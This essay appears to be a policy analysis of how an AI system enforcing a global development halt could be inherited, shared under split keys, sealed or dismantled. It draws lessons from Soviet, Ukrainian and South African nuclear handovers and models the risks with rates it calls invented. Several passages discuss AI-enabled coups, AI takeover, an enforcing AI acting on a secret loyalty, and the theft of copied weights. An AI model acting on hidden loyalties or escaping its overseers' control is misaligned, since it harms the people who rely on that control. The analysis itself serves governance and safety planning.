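The numbers could get worse as the system ages. Drives fail, staff retire, and engineers replace the networks that the system could read. The guardians could hold practice restarts to find such problems. But two weeks of practice every year would add up to nearly a year of running time over 25 years, and whoever is in charge during those weeks could copy the system or refuse to give it back.

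### Who may order a restart?

A person who can restart the system at will has not given it up. In the example above, if the agency's director can declare an emergency alone, he can have the system running again in 12 days. A determined director might even set up a hidden cluster, arrange for inspectors to find it, and use the discovery as his emergency.

The agency could guard against a false emergency by dividing the decision to restart. Inspectors would certify that a violation had happened, several governments would have to release their parts of the key, and the guardians would open the vault only after both. None of these people should work for the director. These steps would delay a restart, and in the example four extra days would erase any advantage from keeping the feeds connected.

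Shutting the system down again may be harder than authorising its restart. While it is running, the people who command it could use it to find reasons or ways to keep it running. To limit this risk, the governments could give its chips licences that expire after 30 days. But each restart would still put decrypted weights on working machines, where somebody could copy them. If each restart carries a 3 per cent chance of an unnoticed copy, ten restarts, including practice runs, carry a 26 per cent chance of at least one.

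Existing law gives little guidance on any of this. The AI Kill Switch Act would let one cabinet secretary order a shutdown after consulting two other officials. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but the order would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered. The bill has no separate procedure for deciding when a model may run again. Letting one official act quickly is reasonable when a mistaken order mainly costs a company money, but a mistaken order to restart an enforcing system could give somebody control of the world's computing.

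The parties could also delete the full system and seal a narrower model that can search sales, electricity and network records for hidden chips but has no skill at hacking or persuasion. It would be slower against a determined violator, and nobody knows how well engineers could remove the dangerous abilities while keeping the useful ones. But a leader who seized it would gain much less, so the guardians could restart it with fewer signatures and practise with it more often.

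## What happened when nuclear arsenals changed hands?

Nobody has yet had to hand over an enforcing AI system, but governments have inherited, shared and dismantled nuclear arsenals. Russia took over the Soviet Union's weapons in 1991, while several new states tried to share command of them. South Africa destroyed its bombs before a majority government could inherit them. Other plans would have given the bomb to an international body or destroyed it altogether, but nobody carried them out.

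### The Soviet succession

Mikhail Gorbachev resigned as president of the Soviet Union on 25 December 1991. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that he signed a decree giving Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, the right to order the use of the country's nuclear weapons. Yeltsin did not come to Gorbachev's office for the handover, but the defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, helped transfer the launch codes and equipment.

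The weapons took much longer to move. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had more than 3,000 strategic (long-range) weapons, and 14 of the 15 Soviet republics had shorter-range tactical ones. American officials had disagreed that September about whether to welcome a breakup. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, thought it would make the old enemy less of a threat, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw some benefit even in the breakup of command over the strategic weapons. James Baker, the secretary of state, reminded Cheney of the bloodshed in Yugoslavia. An enforcing system's rivals might also want it divided because that would weaken it, whether or not divided control was safer.

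The new states combined inheritance with sharing. Yeltsin told CNN that the leaders of the four republics with strategic weapons had put him in control because "they don't want the international community to be worried", the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. But these states had just formed the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a loose association of former Soviet republics, and placed the strategic forces under its joint command, led by Shaposhnikov. Under their rule, which DefenceTalk (2006) describes, Russia's president would decide on nuclear use in agreement with the leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which on paper set a threshold of four out of four.

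In practice Russia seems to have controlled the weapons alone. The Moscow Times called joint control a fiction and said Shaposhnikov had all but admitted as much. In an interview with a Russian newspaper, he said that Yeltsin had drawn up a secret protocol for controlling the arsenal and that everyone followed it. When the interviewer pointed out that the actual controls were inside the Russian Defence Ministry, Shaposhnikov replied only that he had no conflicts with the ministry. The other three leaders had a right to be consulted, but a launch apparently did not require a key from them.

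The joint command soon lost the rest of its role. In February 1992, leaders at a summit in Minsk divided the old Soviet army into strategic forces, general-purpose forces and the armies of individual CIS members. Russia decided in March to form its own armed forces, and by the end of May the joint command had moved out of the former Soviet Defence Ministry. The CIS defence ministers abolished it in June 1993, about 18 months after the Soviet Union ended. The members no longer wanted a common army, and Russia wanted sole control of the nuclear weapons.

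A treaty agency could fail in the same way if it depended on one member for its buildings, staff and equipment. The other members should check that their consent is technically necessary, for example by withholding their signatures during a drill to see whether the system still carries out the order.

### Having a weapon and being able to launch it

Ukraine had one of the world's largest nuclear arsenals on its territory but could not simply fire the missiles. The Moscow Times explained that Soviet launches depended on two sets of codes. Authorising codes confirmed that a leader had approved a strike. Enabling codes, which crews had to type into the control systems, sometimes at the launch site, made it possible to fire. A leader with only the authorising codes could not launch anything, but officers who controlled the enabling codes might be able to launch without the leader.

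Accounts differ on how much the leader's approval mattered. Gorbachev, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a briefcase for authorising a launch. The World (2016) reports that any one of the three was enough, although only the president could lawfully give the order. Arceneaux describes a Russian procedure in which all three officials act together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* states that the General Staff had direct access to the codes and could start an attack without political permission.

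During the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters cut Gorbachev off from the outside world. Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, later said that he had changed the codes during this time, which made all three nuclear briefcases useless. If he did, it was a sensible precaution against the plotters, but it also meant that a general could remove the president from the chain of command.

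The same layers of control would exist in a shared enforcing system.

| Layer of control | Ukraine's strategic weapons in 1992 | A shared enforcing system |
|---|---|---|
| Physical location | Ukraine | The countries that host the data centres |
| Right to decide | Russia's president, with the agreement of three other leaders | The council that votes on orders |
| Authorising codes | Moscow | The holders of the command keys |
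| Enabling codes | Moscow | Whoever can change the software that checks the keys |
| Repair and upkeep | Mostly plants in Russia | The engineers who can retrain and repair the system |

Ukraine still had bargaining power because it could refuse to let the warheads leave, and its missile engineers might eventually have found a way around the locks. A country that hosts an enforcing AI system could be much closer to taking control than Ukraine was. If it obtained unencrypted weights, it could run them on other chips without defeating any lock, although it would still need command keys to use the original system's remote switches.

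### What did Ukraine get for giving up its weapons?

Russia had collected the tactical weapons by May 1992. The last strategic warheads left Kazakhstan in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus in November 1996. The right to launch had passed to Yeltsin in a day, but moving all the weapons to Russia took nearly five years.

Ukraine bargained hardest. It wanted security guarantees before it gave up its weapons, and its parliament did not approve joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, until November 1994. On 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine. OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* reproduces its terms. The three powers promised, among other things:

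- to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, and not to use force against it
- not to use economic pressure to make it serve their own interests
- not to use nuclear weapons against NPT members without such weapons, except in response to an attack
- to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression, or a threat of it, involving nuclear weapons
- to consult if questions arose about these commitments

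They did not promise to defend Ukraine. Euromaidan Press (2014) explains that Ukraine had demanded guarantees amounting to an alliance, which none of the three powers would give. It got the kind of assurances that the nuclear powers had already given other NPT members. Russia broke its promise in 2014 by seizing Crimea, and again in 2022 by invading the rest of the country. Ukraine could call for consultations or go to the Security Council, but Russia has a veto there.

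People still disagree about whether Ukraine should have kept the weapons. Keeping them might have deterred Russia from invading. But in 1994 Ukraine would have had to replace the codes, learn to maintain the warheads and resist pressure from both Russia and the United States while its economy was collapsing. The invasion shows that the security assurances failed, but it doesn't show that Ukraine had a workable alternative.

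Members of a treaty agency might also be asked to surrender a key or a data centre in return for promises. Those promises would protect them least against the member that took control of the system, because the others would have trouble punishing it. Immediate benefits are more reliable. Ukraine received fuel for its power stations in exchange for the uranium in its warheads, and no later Russian government could take back fuel that Ukraine had already burned. A country that gives up its share of an enforcing system could ask for repairs to its computer networks before it hands over its key.

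### South Africa destroys its bombs

South Africa began its weapons programme in 1973 or 1974 (the accounts in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program* differ). Its engineers built six bombs and part of a seventh. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered them to dismantle everything, and they finished before the country joined the NPT on 10 July 1991.

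South Africa's government dismantled its nuclear bombs in secret. Stumpf (1995), of the state Atomic Energy Corporation, recounts that de Klerk told Parliament about the programme on 24 March 1993. The first election open to South Africans of every race took place 13 months later, when the bombs were already gone, so the new government never got to decide whether to keep them.

De Klerk explained that the threat to South Africa had faded as the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola. Joining the NPT also led the United States to lift its nuclear sanctions, according to the FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme*. Critics suspect that the white minority government wanted to keep the bomb from the African National Congress, which was likely to win an open election. South African History Online reports that the government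 destroyed about 12,000 documents, and that people later described this as a way to stop a successor from rebuilding the weapons.

The destruction of the documents supports the critics, but a government that wanted to keep bomb designs away from thieves might also have destroyed them. The Cold War and white rule were ending at the same time, so the timing doesn't show which of the two motivated de Klerk's government, and it could easily have been both.

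An outgoing holder that distrusted its successor could destroy the enforcing system before handing over power, leaving the successor no choice about whether to keep it. The holder's motive might matter less to the successor than losing the system. South Africa's new government did not need nuclear weapons to run the country, but a successor might need the system to maintain the halt.

### How did inspectors check South Africa's account?

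South Africa gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear sites and materials on 30 October 1991, and inspectors arrived in November. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a private website, they found about 400 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium and immediately suspected it had been in bombs. In September 1992, when South Africa had still not admitted ever building a bomb, the IAEA reported that it had found nothing to suggest the list was incomplete.

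After his announcement, de Klerk invited the IAEA to confirm that the weapons programme was over. In September 1993, after spending two years resolving discrepancies in the records, the agency concluded that South Africa's declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what it could have produced. The agency was still working towards a similar conclusion for low-enriched uranium, which isn't suitable for bombs. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) notes that South Africa has never published the exact figures, so outsiders have to trust the inspectors' result.

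This method works because nobody can produce enriched uranium from nothing. For example, if a plant could have made 500 kilograms and its owner shows inspectors 400, they know that up to 100 could be missing. Inspectors might use records of chips and electricity in a similar way to estimate how many large AI models someone could have trained. But those records would not show how many copies of the finished weights existed.

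South Africa also kept its uranium and many of its experts, so it could have rebuilt the bombs much faster than a country starting from nothing. The AI equivalent would be deleting an enforcing system's weights but keeping the chips and the staff. The missing documents made rebuilding harder, but they also left gaps in the history inspectors were trying to check. The parties to an AI handover would face the same tradeoff with training records, which could help inspectors but also make the system easier to rebuild.

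### Should control or destruction come first?

In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work. An earlier American proposal had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that the United States distrusted the Soviet Union. But according to the US Department of Energy's OSTI, Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

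Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that under this plan the United States would give up its bombs in stages, taking each step only after the corresponding stage of international control was in place. Five days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before considering how to make sure that everyone obeyed. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021) gives the deadline for destruction as three months, but an encyclopedia entry, *Baruch Plan*, gives six.

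Each side had a reasonable fear. If the United States destroyed its bombs first, another country might secretly build some before inspections began. If inspections came first, the United States could use its nuclear monopoly to force other countries to accept its terms, and might never destroy its bombs.

Ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from being adopted, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The plan might have failed even with better timing. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb at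 the time.

An outgoing holder that plans to dismantle an enforcing system could face the same dispute. It would want inspectors in every country before it switched the system off, but other governments might refuse to show inspectors their chips while the system could still disable those chips. Both sides would risk less if they moved in small steps. For example, the holder could give up its power to act in each region once that region had registered its chips. If the two sides divided the work into ten equal regions, one that kept its word when the other cheated would lose about a tenth of what was at stake.

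The weights can't be divided this way, because deleting nine copies out of ten leaves the system's abilities intact. The parties would have to exchange access, hardware and territory in stages, then delete all the weights at once near the end. They would also need a neutral judge to decide when each stage was complete, because under Baruch's sequence the holder could otherwise postpone the last step forever.

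### Nuclear weapons for a world police force

Other people wanted to keep some bombs and give them to an international body, which is the closest nuclear parallel to letting an agency inherit an enforcing AI system. Musto (2020), in *Atoms for Police*, traces the idea to a private note written in May 1944 by James Conant, who helped oversee the American bomb project. Conant imagined an international commission that would keep an arsenal in Canada, protected by an air force and 10,000 men. The guards could bomb any country that tried to seize the arsenal, including Canada or the United States.

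By October 1945, Conant was more worried about the guards. He wrote to Grenville Clark, an American lawyer who campaigned for world government, that some ideology or leader might capture the small group in charge. He would want to be sure that the group had only enough bombs to destroy a few cities.

A month later, the politician Harold Stassen proposed giving the UN 25 atomic bombs, five at each of five bases around the world. No country could supply more than a fifth of the force's personnel, and nobody would make any more bombs. A retired general, George Fielding Eliot, objected that about 5,000 men would have the power of life and death over everyone else, and asked who would guard them. The chemist Harold Urey feared that another Hitler might take over the force. He would rather have police with sidearms arrest him for making a bomb than have UN planes threaten his whole city.

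Stassen replied that a complete ban would reward whoever broke it, because even a small country with a few hidden bombs could give orders to the great powers. If the UN kept its bombs at five bases, no attacker could destroy them all at once. Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, objected that a great power could use its Security Council veto to protect itself or a smaller ally, leaving nobody with the legal authority to use the bombs.

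Clark and the lawyer Louis Sohn later drafted detailed amendments to the UN Charter that would disarm every country and create a world peace force. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) adapt their work in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*. In this version, no country may supply more than 5 per cent of the force, and each region of the world hosts between 5 and 10 per cent of the force's weapons, so that nobody can gain much by seizing one region's stocks. The force may not have nuclear weapons, but it is meant to be able to destroy those held by others.

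Governments were less willing to rule out nuclear weapons for a world police force. Duncan Sandys, Britain's defence minister, suggested in 1958 that such a force keep small nuclear weapons after every country had disarmed. In talks with the United States in the summer of 1961, the Soviet Union objected that nobody could guarantee such a force would not serve one state's expansion. It cited the recent UN operation in the Congo, which it blamed for the overthrow and killing of the country's leader, Patrice Lumumba. American negotiators still left open in 1962 whether the force would have nuclear weapons, because without them it might be helpless against a country that had hidden some.

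Urey's objection is weaker against an enforcing system, which could switch off one laboratory without harming the city around it. Eliot's and Attlee's objections apply with little change. Limiting what the force could do, as Conant wanted, also makes sense for an AI system. A model that can only find hidden chips is like a very small arsenal. But geographical dispersal protects an AI system much less than it protects bombs, because a thief who seizes one working copy of the weights has the whole model rather than a share of it.

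### Schelling's race to rearm

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy for half a century, doubted that eliminating nuclear weapons would make the world safer. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he complained that supporters of disarmament had not worked out what would happen in a major war. The world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, but countries invented, built and used them before the Second World War ended.

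Schelling starts by asking what it means to "have" the bomb. Switzerland has hardly any standing army, he wrote, but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. He thought one should likewise ask how many nuclear weapons a country could build and how quickly. The United States took about five years to build its first two, while a country that had already made them might need a few weeks. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, so he thought a responsible government would probably hide some and assume that others had done the same.

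If a war then seemed likely, every former nuclear power would hurry to rebuild its arsenal. The first to succeed could bomb its rivals' laboratories, demand that they admit its inspectors, or attack their leaders and call for surrender. Each would know this, so each would keep targets chosen and plans ready for rebuilding at short notice. Schelling concluded that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis."

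He also mentioned ways the race might be less dangerous. Countries could deter rearmament by making it known that they would rearm in response, or they could agree to rebuild small arsenals together under inspection. He thought the world had become fairly good at living with nuclear weapons, after more than 63 years without anyone using them in war. His comparison is less convincing to anyone who attributes those years mostly to luck.

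The race to rebuild could be worse with enforcing systems. The first country to rebuild its bombs would have to threaten or attack its rivals to stop them from rebuilding theirs, but an enforcing system is designed to stop other AI projects. Its owner could shut down rival attempts and call this ordinary enforcement.

Suppose two countries could each rebuild such a system in 60 days. One starts in secret, and the other notices after 20 days and is ready to respond on day 23. If the second country starts its own project that day, the first will have the only working system for 23 days. But the second country also has 37 days to stop the first project by other means. If rebuilding took only 15 days, the first country would finish before anyone noticed. Rivals that dismantle their systems therefore have good reason to make rebuilding slow, as long as ordinary inspectors can maintain the halt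 in the meantime.

Schelling was also sceptical of "strategic escrow", in which countries would store their warheads away from their missiles under international supervision. An enemy could then disable a weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the road between them, and inspections would reveal where the warheads were. An AI system in escrow has similar weak points if the guardians store its weights, keys and hardware separately. If a saboteur has an independent 5 per cent chance of destroying each of these, there is a 14 per cent chance that the system cannot be restarted. Spare copies would lower this risk but raise the risk of theft.

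### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear weapons are physical objects, so when a warhead left Ukraine for Russia, Ukraine no longer had it, and both sides could count the trains. By contrast, an outgoing holder of an AI system could transfer or delete the model's weights in front of witnesses and still have a copy. Both inheritance and dismantling would therefore be harder to verify with an AI system than nuclear history suggests.

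Warheads also have no goals, so Yeltsin needed the codes and the cooperation of the officers who worked with them, but he had no reason to doubt the weapons themselves. An AI system that enforces a halt might act on a secret loyalty or misunderstand its mandate. It also might not refuse an order or leak it to the press, as the officers could. The peaceful transfer of 1991 is therefore weak evidence that an AI system would change hands safely.

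Owning warheads does not prevent other countries from building them. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, but the Soviet Union still tested one in August 1949. An enforcing system is supposed to stop rival projects, so whoever inherited it could keep a monopoly, which no nuclear power has managed to do. Dismantling the system could also do more harm than dismantling warheads. When South Africa gave up its six bombs, it did not become easier for other countries to build their own, but destroying an enforcing system might end a halt that depended on it.

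Other countries had nuclear weapons throughout the Soviet and South African cases. If Yeltsin or one of his successors had tried to rule the world with the arsenal he inherited, the United States, Britain, France and China could have retaliated. The sole owner of an AI system that enforces a halt would face no rival with a comparable system. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. The United States neither handed over nor destroyed its weapons, and the monopoly ended because the Soviet Union built a bomb.

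## When does each choice carry the least risk?

The parties can work out which probabilities matter most in an AI handover, and how much each would have to change before a different choice became the safest, even though nobody can estimate those probabilities from nuclear history.

### A simple comparison

Suppose the halt must last T years. Let a be the chance each year that a holder abuses the system, and r the chance each year that dangerous development resumes and nobody stops it. Let q be the one-time risk of the handover itself, for example that a thief copies the weights while engineers are moving them. The chance of avoiding every one of these disasters is:

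(1 − q)(1 − a − r)^T

All the rates in this table are invented.

| Choice | a | r | q | 2 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | 2% | 0.5% | 0 | 95% | 60% | 28% |
| Sharing | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 92% | 70% | 45% |
| Dismantling, weak human monitoring | 0 | 4% | 0 | 92% | 44% | 13% |
| Dismantling, good human monitoring | 0 | 1% | 0 | 98% | 82% | 61% |

Sharing carries a 5 per cent risk at the start but cuts the combined yearly risk from 2.5 to 1.5 per cent. That reduction takes about five years to offset the initial 5 per cent, so inheritance is safer for a short halt and sharing for a longer one. The risk of dismantling depends almost entirely on the inspectors who take over. With these numbers, dismantling is safer than inheritance if r is below 2.5 per cent, and safer than sharing over 20 years if r is below about 1.75 per cent.

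Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as people stay in a situation, from step risks, which come from moving to a new one. The danger of an asteroid strike is a state risk because it grows with every year of waiting. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to AI. Each month of using a model carries a state risk, and each gain in ability from training a stronger one carries a step risk. In the formula, a and r are state risks and q is a step risk. Parties that expect a long halt can accept a risky step if it leads to a safer state.

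The table doesn't show that any choice is the safest. If the risk of abuse under inheritance is 1 per cent a year instead of 2, inheritance scores 74 per cent over 20 years and beats sharing, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those two figures. In a post for Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last a thousand years or more. Spread evenly, that is about 0.005 per cent a year, roughly a four-hundredth of the table's figure for inheritance. Caplan was not considering an institution that owned an enforcing system, which would presumably raise the chance, but nobody knows by how much. He warned that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could be helping to bring about totalitarianism.

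The formula also counts every unstopped project as a disaster, although some might end harmlessly. The AI Futures Project estimates a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if companies move at full speed from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses this as the upper end of a range and also tries 25 per cent. If a quarter of unstopped projects end in catastrophe and every abuse still counts in full, sharing and dismantling tie at 82 per cent over 20 years, even with weak monitoring, while inheritance reaches 65 per cent.

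### Is permanent rule worse than an AI catastrophe?

So far the comparison has given abuse and uncontrolled development equal weight, but each choice carries a different mix of risks. Over 20 years, inheritance has a 32 per cent chance of abuse and an 8 per cent chance that dangerous development resumes. Sharing has an 8 per cent chance of abuse, a 17 per cent chance that development resumes and a 5 per cent chance that the handover goes wrong. Dismantling with weak monitoring has no chance of abuse but a 56 per cent chance that development resumes.

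Suppose abuse is w times as bad as resumption, and a failed handover is as bad as resumption. With weak monitoring, inheritance has the lowest expected harm if w is below about 0.6, sharing if w is between about 0.6 and 4, and dismantling if w is above about 4. With good monitoring, dismantling is best unless w is below about a third. The moral question of how bad abuse is relative to resumption therefore matters less if the parties can build a good inspectorate.

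Permanent rule could be the worse disaster, partly because people would have to live under it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* uses the philosopher Toby Ord's term "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" for such a regime, and says a truly perpetual one could be as bad as extinction, or possibly worse. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits contributed to some of history's greatest catastrophes. They fear that such a person with advanced technology could cause enormous suffering.

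In an online exchange about AI-enabled coups, a commenter questioned the arguments that a struggle for world power favours sadists and schemers, and that moral progress would stop once nobody could challenge the ruler in public. The commenter thought that seizing power with AI might take less will to dominate and more technical foresight than earlier coups did. The commenter also suggested that AI-written persuasion might ruin public debate in a free society, while a wise dictator could set up new ways to encourage moral progress. The possibility of a wise dictator is a poor basis for choosing inheritance, since the parties could not replace a dictator who turned out to be unwise.

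An AI catastrophe could be worse than a permanent regime because it might kill everyone. People under such a regime would at least be alive, and some of their rulers might care about them. Even an AI that took control without killing anyone might want things that people would consider worthless. One writer guessed that AIs that took over would do much worse with the universe's resources, achieving perhaps 10 to 30 per cent of the value.

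Davidson told AXRP he would rank AI-enabled coups second to AI takeover in importance, and above terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons. Few people want to kill everyone, he argued, but many want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI. He could easily imagine them keeping power for a very long time once they had seized it. He thought extra effort would do more good against coups than against AI takeover, because fewer people work on preventing coups. Elsewhere, he has suggested that one person's rule over the world might be even worse than an AI's.

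His ranking doesn't determine w. Importance depends on how likely a disaster is as well as how bad it would be, so he could rank coups second and still think them as bad as the risk he ranks first. The neglect of coups is a good reason for researchers to study them, but it gives the people deciding what to do with an enforcing system no reason to count abuse as worse.

The two disasters can also happen together. Davidson explained that a president might seize power with an AI army, believing it was loyal, and later lose control to the AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes the opposite problem, where an AI that faithfully pursues human goals gives someone more power than any human can plausibly be trusted with. Better alignment would make an inherited system less likely to betray its owner but more useful to an owner who wanted to rule.

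Dismantling doesn't remove the danger of permanent rule either. Scher and colleagues argue that without a halt, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people will control it. If the parties dismantle the enforcing system and dangerous development resumes, it could lead to the same kind of rule they were trying to prevent. Barnett and Scher still consider bad lock-in the main remaining danger of a halt. They compare four possible futures and rate an internationally agreed halt "low" for loss of control, misuse and war, but "mid" for lock-in.

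### Risks that change over time

The yearly risks are unlikely to stay constant. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models two rival countries that pause AI development together, with one starting six months behind the other. The number of chips doubles every six months during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country can advance if it secretly breaks the agreement. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement at the start, but fewer than six if it did so after two years.

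A shorter catch-up time leaves the other country less time to respond, so each side needs more monitoring to deter the other. Eventually the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. In Gan's example, the pause lasts 18.9 months before this happens. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement never works. At the original cost, the pause lasts 25.5 months if both countries also commit to safety research that each can verify. By comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed an American and Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040, or 60 months.

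These figures depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, and the parties could slow the process by limiting the production of chips. But a similar process would affect any halt that relied on human inspectors. If r is 1 per cent in the first year after dismantling and rises by 0.2 percentage points every year, the chance of getting through 20 years is 55 per cent, compared with 82 per cent if r stays at 1 per cent. Inspectors who are good enough on the day of the handover may therefore not be good enough ten years later.

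Safety research has the opposite effect. Gan assumes that a year of research at the usual level of funding cuts the danger of every later model by nearly two-thirds. If so, a violator who started in the tenth year of a halt might be less likely to cause a catastrophe than one who started in the first. But the research would help only if the violator used it, and a violator in a hurry might not.

The risk of abuse could rise as the recipient's leaders change, or fall if courts and member governments learn to supervise the owner better. If the parties expect abuse to become more likely and human monitoring to improve, they have reason to keep the system at first and dismantle it later.

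### How long must the halt last?

The length of the halt has a large effect on the ranking, and it isn't a fixed number. Barnett and Scher want a halt to last until researchers have justified confidence that they can proceed without risking a catastrophe, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They recommend preparing for a long halt, since world leaders can always shorten it. They suggest these conditions for lifting the restrictions:

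- a field of alignment research that has solved problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
- a cautious AI development project that the whole world can monitor

World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. None of these conditions has a precise threshold, so people could disagree for years about whether the world had met them.

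Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for better examples in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of these treaties specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mainly covered how a country could leave.

Finke explains that the conditions that best measure safety are usually the hardest to verify. Everyone can agree on whether five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Expert judgement about progress in safety research is more informative, though experts may disagree and governments may distrust them. A rule that allows development to resume after a period without AI accidents would be easier to check. But somebody could cause an accident to prolong the halt, and a good record with weak AI doesn't show that stronger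 AI will be safe.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan shows why governments may be unable to promise a restart that is both safe and early. In his example, researchers must reduce the danger of the final model by a factor of 57 to meet a monthly limit on risk. This takes at least 17.2 months if they devote all their computing power to safety, and the deadline allows 30. If safety research is half as productive as he assumes, the work takes more than 34 months, and the government has to either miss the deadline or exceed the risk limit.

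One supporter of a halt thought people could leave these questions for later, just as a family would put out a house fire before deciding whether to use the stove again. Waiting is reasonable if governments impose the halt together and will decide together how to end it. Waiting is riskier if one group owns the enforcing system, because the other parties may have little bargaining power once it is running. In that case, the group and the other parties should agree before the halt begins on how the group will give up the system, even if they can't yet agree on when AI development may resume.

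### Keeping options open

People who expect to learn something important often do better to avoid decisions they can't reverse. For a handover, the most useful thing to learn is whether human inspectors can maintain the halt.

Suppose the parties think inspectors are equally likely to hold r to 1 per cent or only to 4 per cent, and that two years of trials would reveal which. The other rates are the same as in the table. Over 20 years, four plans give these results:

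| Plan | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|
| Dismantle at once | 63% |
| Share at once and keep sharing | 70% |
| Share at once, then dismantle after two years if the trials go well | 74% |
| Let one recipient inherit for two years, then dismantle if the trials go well or share if they don't | 74% |

The last two plans do better because the parties can use what they learn. Inheritance is very slightly safer before rounding, but only if the recipient gives up the system when the trials end. If there is even a 4 per cent chance that the recipient would instead keep the system for all 20 years, sharing first is safer.

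An inherited system is technically easy to share or dismantle, since its owner has every part. But inheritance may be the hardest choice to reverse politically, because the owner can use the system to resist. Dismantling is technically harder to undo, but it gives nobody the power to stop the parties from changing their minds. How long they would need to rebuild the system depends on how much they destroyed.

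Both honest guardians and dishonest rulers could use a sealed system again, so sealing lowers r compared with deletion but raises a above zero. If both disasters are equally bad, sealing is better only when it lowers r by more than it raises a.

For example, suppose inspectors are weak and sealing the system cuts r from 4 to 2.5 per cent while adding 0.5 percentage points to a. The chance of getting through 20 years rises from 44 to 54 per cent. If inspectors are good, sealing might cut r only from 1 to 0.8 per cent while adding the same amount to a, and the chance falls from 82 to 77 per cent. The case for escrow is therefore strongest early on and weakens as inspectors improve.

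### A staged handover

The parties could combine the choices by first narrowing the system, then sharing it, and dismantling it once people have shown that they can do its work. Published plans describe such stages mainly for building up human control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out five phases leading to an international AI agency. National institutes first test advanced models, then share data and develop common safeguards. Later they try out cryptographic remote monitoring, and finally they audit data centres for tampering with the chips' monitoring features. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to a full halt.

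These plans start without an enforcing system, so they don't cover how to retire one. Scher and Thiergart come closer in a short story about a company whose superhuman AI sets up worldwide monitoring. Even with that much help, they expect the project to need substantial trust, political support and research time. A staged handover would have to build up the human institutions while taking the AI apart. It might look like this:

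| Stage | What the parties do | Test they must pass before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Remove the system's robots, its access to private messages and its general hacking ability, but let it find hidden chips and switch them off | An outside team tries 300 times to make the system use a power it is supposed to have lost, and never succeeds |
| Share | Give keys to five holders, any three of whom can approve an order | In surprise drills, every possible group of three sends an order within six hours, and every pair fails |
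| Prepare to dismantle | Let inspectors do the work while the system only watches | Without its help, inspectors find and stop 60 hidden test clusters, each in less than half the estimated breakout time |
| Dismantle | Seal the weights for a trial period, then delete them | Inspectors pass the same test again before the deletion |

Narrowing comes first because it quickly reduces what any owner could do, and the parties can do it while still arguing about who should hold the keys. Sharing comes next because it makes it harder for one owner to restore the powers that were removed. Deletion comes last because it would do the most harm if the inspectors turned out not to be ready.

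The tests need to be large because a short run of successes is weak evidence. If 300 attempts to misuse the system all fail, up to 1 per cent of such attempts could still plausibly succeed. If inspectors find all 60 test clusters, they could still plausibly miss about 5 per cent of similar ones. If a serious violator appears once every five years on average, a 5 per cent miss rate makes r equal to 0.2 × 5 per cent, or 1 per cent a year, as in the table's example of good monitoring. If a violator appears every year, inspectors would need to find about 300 test clusters in a row to justify the same value of r.

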